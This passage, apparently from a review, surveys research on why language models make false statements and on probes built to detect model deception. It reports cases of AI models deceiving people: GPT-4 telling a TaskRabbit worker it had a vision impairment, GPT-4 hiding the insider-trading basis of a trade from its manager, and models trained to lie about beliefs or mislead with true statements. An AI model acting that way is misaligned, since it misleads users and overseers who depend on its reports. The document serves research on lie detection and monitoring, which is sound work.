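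*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the method's inventors, is the most direct test of prediction. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They then asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

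None of these tools improved the predictions, whichever of three model families made them. The tools sometimes gave the agents useful information but misled them about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. With natural language autoencoders, that link appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

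The test excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The tools might therefore be more useful for generating hypotheses to test, which is how the auditors of Opus 4.6 used them. More accurate reconstruction may not be enough to improve the predictions, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reproducing a model's activations more closely does not necessarily reproduce its behaviour more closely.

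## False statements made without intent

A chatbot can state a falsehood without intending to mislead. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with cases that a chatbot had invented and the lawyers had believed were real. Chatbots can produce such falsehoods in at least four ways.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but a model might name the Smiths instead.

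| Source of the error | How it arises | What one would expect inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Training did not leave the fact in the parameters | Nothing favours "Oasis" over other bands |
| Fact not retrieved | The parameters hold the fact, but this question does not bring it out | Some activations favour "Oasis", but too weakly to decide the output |
| Imitated human error | Many training texts name the Smiths | The model recalls "the Smiths" in the same way as a true fact |
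| Agreement with the user | The user has suggested the Smiths | The suggestion raises the logit of "the Smiths", and removing it restores "Oasis" |

The wrong answer is the same in all four cases, but asking again helps a little to tell them apart. If the model answers "Oasis" after the user's suggestion is removed, the error probably came from agreeing with the user. If a different wording produces "Oasis", the fact was not missing. If every wording fails, the fact may still be in the model, because another wording might work. A consistent wrong answer could be a common error from the training text or the model's most likely guess. Outsiders in 2023 could not check which, because they did not have GPT-4's training text.

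### How a model recalls a fact

The most detailed account of fact recall in 2023 came from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave the largest GPT-2 model and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had located facts in the MLP layers in the middle of the network. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers matter too, and described three steps:

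1. The MLP layers, mainly the early ones, add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention moves information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use this information to extract the right attribute from the subject's position.

To find out in which layers information reaches the last token, the researchers blocked that token from attending to the subject, a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

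The researchers also decoded the vector at the subject's last token as if it were the model's final output and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

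When GPT-2's layer outputs were decoded in the same way, the final answer was the top token for at least one attention layer in 68% of prompts, and for at least one MLP layer in 31%. At the subject's position, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates.

This is good evidence about how two models recall facts, but Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they did not show which step fails when an answer is wrong. The steps also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

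### Facts seen only once

In November 2023, Kalai and Vempala offered a statistical explanation that does not depend on how the network works. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The explanation starts with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

It starts from a simpler task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

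$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misclassified statements}$$

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a classifier can only guess whether a given date is right. It will misclassify half of the statements, so the model's own statements about that birthday will nearly always be wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in a corpus can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. Suppose a corpus contains 10 million correct statements of birthdays, and 2 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining statements do not mention that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. If a model trained on this corpus is asked birthday questions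 in the same proportions, it will have to guess the answers to about 20% of them, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the source. In the example, $s$ is 0.2, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.042, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 15% of the questions wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.9 and the result would guarantee nothing. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the 2023 bound instead guarantees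 nothing when the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how likely the facts are.

The bound holds even if the model memorises every once-seen fact, because those facts serve only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. It does not apply to every model, since one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model predicts text badly. Training a model to predict text tends to make $\delta$ small, and OpenAI's measurements from 2023 showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

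Miao and Kearns tested the theory in simulations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that false statements varied with the novelty of the training data, as the theory predicted. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving selected training examples extra weight, which cut false statements by up to 40%.

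A model can also lack facts that were in its training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that even in a world with a finite number of random facts, a model with limited memory will accept many false statements as true.

### Why grading keeps the errors

Developers train assistants further, partly to stop them from guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than "I don't know" even for a birthday, where $p$ may be 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave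 three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for guessing is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

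The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did right answers, so a developer who chose between models by accuracy would reject the remedy. These tests show that common scores reward guessing. Because they used existing models, they do not show how much less a model trained under different scoring would guess.

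### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied how an assistant avoids guessing. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Attribution graphs suggested that Claude declines to answer by default. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Claude answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by changing the "known answer" features in Claude itself.

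| Question | Usual response | Change to "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Suppressed | Declines, if the change is large enough |

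Claude made a false statement without any intervention when asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that Karpathy did not write. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features enough to stop Claude from declining. The experiment does not settle whether Claude lacked the correct titles or failed to retrieve them.

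The interventions are good evidence that these features influence whether Claude answers. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Earlier work by Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) supports the general idea. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and used these directions to make it refuse questions about ones it recognised.

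Two studies from 2026 suggest that recognising a gap in knowledge often isn't enough to make a model decline to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues gave ten open models a mix of answerable questions and questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. They compared the highest logit of any token that begins a reply such as "I don't know" with the highest logit of any other token. The difference predicted fairly well which questions were answerable, but for 27% of the unanswerable ones, the logit for answering was still higher.

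In a typical model, about 5% of the attention heads and MLP layers accounted for the choice between answering and declining. The components that favoured answering tended to act earlier, and those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the components that favoured declining by up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that received unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that were needlessly refused from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the "answer-promoting" components unexpectedly made the models answer more often, so that label does not fully describe what they do.

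This result and the finding that Claude declines by default may both be right despite their apparent conflict, since the models were trained differently and an unanswerable question is not the same as an unfamiliar name. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one direction in a model's activations perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but lowers the logits of tokens that begin a refusal. When the model was asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the probability of "Nor", the start of the country's name, was already about 99% at a late layer.

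### Whether the explanations compete

The statistical and mechanistic accounts mostly explain different things. The statistical account explains why training produces models that guess, and it estimates how often they will be wrong about a class of facts. It cannot predict that Claude will get a question about Karpathy wrong and decline one about Batson. The circuit in Claude helps explain that difference, but not why training left the circuit so prone to error.

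Both accounts apply to the Batkin example. The base model's "Pickleball" is the kind of guess Kalai and colleagues predict, and the apology comes from a mechanism that further training added or strengthened. If Kalai and colleagues are right about grading, rewarding guesses should make that mechanism easier to suppress. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing their "can't answer" features.

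The accounts could still differ on how many errors come from missing facts. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a model as holding a fact if it could supply the fact after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalling the fact if it could answer four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could generate reasoning before answering. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

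Rare facts were mostly present but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the facts it held from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. The definitions somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of recall, because a fact counted as present after one success but as recalled only if the model passed all four questions. The results also don't refute the argument about facts seen only once, since a fact on Wikipedia is usually much better documented than a birthday that appears only in one obituary.

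Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for unretrieved facts inside eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model produced the wrong first token, they used a trained probe on its middle layers to rank the right token against the first tokens of other answers of the same type. The probe ranked the right token first in 27–31% of failures, depending on the model, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels.

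They also found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt layout but not another. Copying the residual stream from a successful run into a failed one, about three quarters of the way through the network, restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying it from a run on a different question did so in at most 12%. This is strong evidence that these particular facts were present in the model.

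When the researchers raised the correct first token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers, the model chose that token in 83–92% of failures but gave a fully correct answer in only 30–38%. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it as a general correction method.

### Falsehoods outside both accounts

Neither account covers imitated human error in much detail. Kalai and colleagues mention "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause, and say that later training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but their bound assumes that the training text is free of errors. The circuit in Claude would probably not stop the model from repeating such errors, because popular misconceptions tend to be about familiar subjects, so the features that suppress declining would be active.

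A model's tendency to agree with the user is also a separate problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes it to training on human feedback, because people have been shown to prefer answers that agree with them. That could explain why a model learns to agree, but not which of its components turn the user's opinion into a false answer. The circuit for familiar names does not explain this either, because it concerns whether Claude recognises a subject, not what the user believes about it.

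A fifth source of error is that a model can recall the relevant facts and still misapply them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

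Hu and colleagues also wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues propose that an association common in the training text outweighs the detail that should decide the answer. Their mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact. They examined only the models' answers, so competition between associations inside the models remains a hypothesis.

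## Telling deception from error

Deception is output meant to produce a false belief in someone. None of the errors described so far requires such an aim, and a deceptive answer can look exactly like any of them. To show that a model deceived someone, researchers would have to establish three things about its internals:

1. Truth: the model represents the fact that its answer contradicts.
2. Audience: the model represents what the answer will lead the reader to believe or do.
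3. Cause: this expected effect on the reader makes the model give the false answer.

Suppose a model represents Oasis as the right answer to the question about the Boardwalk club, but answers "the Smiths" because the user suggested them. The answer contradicts what the model represents, so it is more than ignorance. It still isn't deception, because the model gave that answer due to the user's suggestion, not because of what it would lead the user to believe.

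### Two cases from 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the best-known example. The non-profit Alignment Research Center was testing whether GPT-4 could acquire resources by itself. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

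The testers later published a longer transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the situation they had set up. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, instructed it to hire a human, and gave it a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher operated the browser for the model. When the model got stuck, the researcher replaced one of its reasoning steps with a hint to go back to the worker. The model came up with the excuse itself, but the testers withheld the exact wording of the initial prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether it encouraged concealment.

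In November 2023, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described a similar case in a simulation where GPT-4 played a stock trader. GPT-4 received an inside tip and traded on it, although its manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable. It then hid the real reason for the trade from the manager.

Both cases show that GPT-4 could produce misleading text without an explicit request to lie. The researchers examined only text, so neither case shows what happened inside the model. The sentence about making up an excuse is also output, so Bowman's warning about the reasons that models give applies to it, even though it looks like a statement of intent. GPT-4's training data contained many stories in which someone with a secret invents an excuse, and the model could have continued that pattern without representing what the worker would believe. Researchers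 would have needed access to the activations to tell whether it was doing this or intended to deceive.

### How to train a truth probe

Most of the work on activations has addressed only whether a model represents the truth. Researchers label a set of statements true or false and train a probe on the activation $h$ that each one produces, usually at its last token. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

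Here $w$ is a direction in activation space, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the logistic loss

$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right)$$

where $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ is the score of statement $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum for a true statement and 2.13 for a false one, so training pushes true and false statements towards opposite ends of the direction.

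Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a probe with three hidden layers. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for its Llama 2 7B. When the researchers asked OPT whether statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, it was right about 54% of the time.

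The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself. It classified 56–64% of them correctly, depending on the layer, or 65–71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that these sentences were vaguer than those in the training set. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

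The probe detects falsehood rather than lying, despite the paper's title. The researchers give an innocent reason why a model might write something that its activations then mark as false. A model cannot take back a token. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true continuations remain, and GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. A probe might detect the error at the end of the sentence, but that would not show that the model represented the truth when it chose "smallest". Evidence of deception has to come from the moment the model commits to the false answer, or earlier.

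### Searching for truth without labels

Another drawback of training on labels is that people must already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation for each version. To stop the probe from merely detecting the word "Yes" or "No", they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions.

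A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss is lower when one of the two probabilities is small.

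| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can separate answers into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and kept the better result.

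"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had already been trained on most of these datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for favouring one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only model of the same general type as GPT-4, CCS reached only 61.7%.

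In an experiment more directly relevant to deception, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, expecting the models to imitate the wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still contained information about the right answer when its output became less reliable. This does not show deception, because the experiment gave the model no reason to mislead anyone.

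### What else the probes could have found

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B, another Meta model, and added "not" to the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of the labelled probes' accuracy over three layers.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
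| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | Other topics | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and most of the probes that weren't trained on negations did worse than that. Adding negated examples to the training set helped less than one might expect, given that the probes had then seen the positive version of each test statement.

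CCS did no better than chance on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, with accuracies of 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe gave the positive sentences an average probability of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04. The probe reached a low loss by detecting the word "not", although subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better normalisation would not remove the underlying problem, because many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency condition. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

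$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

A probe that detects true and commonly believed statements is perfectly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that, in CCS, removing the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question leaves the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge either.

Probes trained on labelled statements have a similar weakness, because people can label only statements whose truth they can determine. Among those statements, "true" applies to nearly the same ones as "easy to verify online" or "true or asserted in textbooks", so a probe may be detecting one of these properties instead of truth. This matters for identifying deception, because a model might represent what most people believe without treating it as correct.

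Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them and invests according to his own. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to count as a representation of truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Sharkey and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2025. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. They think that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

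### Replies to the objection

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) offered an explanation for probes' failures on negated sentences. A close association, such as that between Beijing and China, goes with truth in positive sentences ("Beijing is in China") but with falsehood in negated ones ("Beijing is not in China"). A probe trained only on positive sentences can therefore learn to detect association instead of truth, and will then get negated sentences backwards. Training on statements together with their opposites should make the probe rely less on association.

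They tested this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. Training probes on opposites did improve transfer to other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common that a shared representation related to truth is a plausible explanation.

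The researchers also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. For negated statements about cities, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text, because the model gives a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

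To test whether the models used what the probes found, they changed the activations. Their probe used a simple direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

They gave the model Spanish translations to label as true or false, and added the probe's direction $\theta$ to the activations at the end of a false statement or subtracted it at the end of a true one. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one, or a true statement "FALSE" as confidently as a false one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction learned from cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true ones look false. A direction from logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.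 A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction affects the output.

These experiments answer much of the objection about negation and give evidence that a model can use the direction, at least when the prompt asks it to label statements. They do not answer other parts of the objection. Marks and Tegmark accept that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also could not fully explain why a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored as high as 0.70, though truth and likelihood are closely correlated for Spanish vocabulary. They deliberately excluded deception from their definition of truth. *Truth is universal*, a 2024 reply, reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. It too attributes the earlier failures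 to how the probes generalised rather than to a lack of information in the model.

### Detecting instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They contrasted the model's activations under instructions to be honest with its activations under instructions to deceive, rather than contrasting true and false statements. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception not seen in training. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

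For practical use, the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate is more informative. The original figure was at least 96% detection with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes another reproduction, with 86.7% detection on a set of role-playing scenarios at the same false-alarm rate.

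Deception is presumably rare, so even a detector with the best of these figures would probably raise mostly false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 73.2% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would, out of 100,000 responses, flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. About 93% of its alarms would be false. It could still help people choose which responses to inspect more closely.

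It is also unclear what this probe learned. The training data in the 2026 reproduction contained only true statements, paired with different instructions, so the probe may have learned how an instruction to deceive changes the activations. If so, it would probably do worse on a model that lies without being told to.

### When nobody gives the instruction

Cooney and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, which covers the model's relation to the truth but not to its audience. They first had 31 open models, with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors they tried did better on more capable models.

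Next the researchers needed models that lied because of their training. Such models are hard to produce, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to represent the sky as green, or might simply learn to produce the sentence as a reflex, and neither would be lying. The researchers surveyed seven families of existing models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their statements were supposed to contradict.

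They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some of these models treated the user as female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, such a model used the feminine form, "je suis allée", and wrote in its reasoning that it did so because the user was female. When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it again wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but answered that it had no information. Control questions covered topics the model had no secret about, such as the user's age.

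| Detector | Evidence it uses | Balanced accuracy on the trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The written reasoning | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations after a follow-up question | 0.65 |
| Two earlier detectors | Activations, or the probabilities of answers to follow-up questions | 0.52 and 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that do not read the reasoning had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the corresponding base models lied because of a prompt. The judge's advantage is partly artificial, because the researchers selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. It also depends on written reasoning staying readable, which has become less certain.

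Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with high confidence, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. They also point out that building a test for these detectors is circular, because researchers must prove that a model believes something other than what it states, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect.

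*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers one explanation for why a probe trained to detect truth can fail when a model lies. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. A probe trained only on honest contexts cannot distinguish the two, and may learn to detect the coming answer instead of the true one. If it does, it will label false answers as true when the model lies. In the experiments, which used randomly assigned codes for answers, probes trained only on honest contexts had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, meaning they almost always ranked false answers above true ones. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned to answer falsely through reward training.

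This is good evidence that some failed probes had missed information that was still there, but it probably doesn't explain all the failures. The deception probe in Cooney's comparison had been trained on both honest and deceptive instructions, and its performance still dropped to near chance on the models trained to lie.

Role-play makes deception harder to identify. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on responses in which models played characters who contradict established facts, and many of the probes failed. It also notes that some probes described as deception detectors had in effect been trained on lies. But failures on role-play are hard to interpret, because an answer given in character may be neither a lie nor deceptive. If the prompt leads the model to represent the character's view as true, the answer is not a lie under Cooney's definition, and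 it does not deceive a user who asked for the character.

The newest detection results are more encouraging. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. The probes read six layers, from about a third of the way through the network to near the end. However, their training labels mark whether a response contains a falsehood, so a successful probe does not show what caused the falsehood.

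Tests of lying often give the model a motive to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from a collection called Liars' Bench. A reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. This is a sensible way to label data, but a probe can learn these labels without detecting any representation of the audience.

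A model can also mislead someone with a true statement, which leaves no falsehood for a truth probe to detect. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. For example, an assistant that had deleted a file might answer a question about it by saying that it makes backups every Monday. To detect this as deception, a probe would have to find what the model represents about the user's likely conclusion, which most probes do not look for.

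### Answers withheld from harmful users

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for the cause of false answers in one simple setting. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and put them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model often chose the wrong option rather than refusing, without being told to. Liars' Bench includes lies told in response to similar "harm pressure" questions.

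| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Harmful intent stated | 48.1% |
| Harmful intent stated, one refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful intent stated, "harm detection" raised on the wrong option | 81% |

The researchers considered three explanations, one of which was that the statement might have changed which option the model represented as correct. They checked this using the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues had found in the same model. These features were weaker than usual but still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model mostly still represented the right answer.

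Alternatively, the model might have selected the right answer as usual and later swapped it for the wrong one. In that case, the attention heads that normally pick out the right option should still have attended to it. Under harm pressure they often attended more to the wrong option, so the problem arose before or during the selection.

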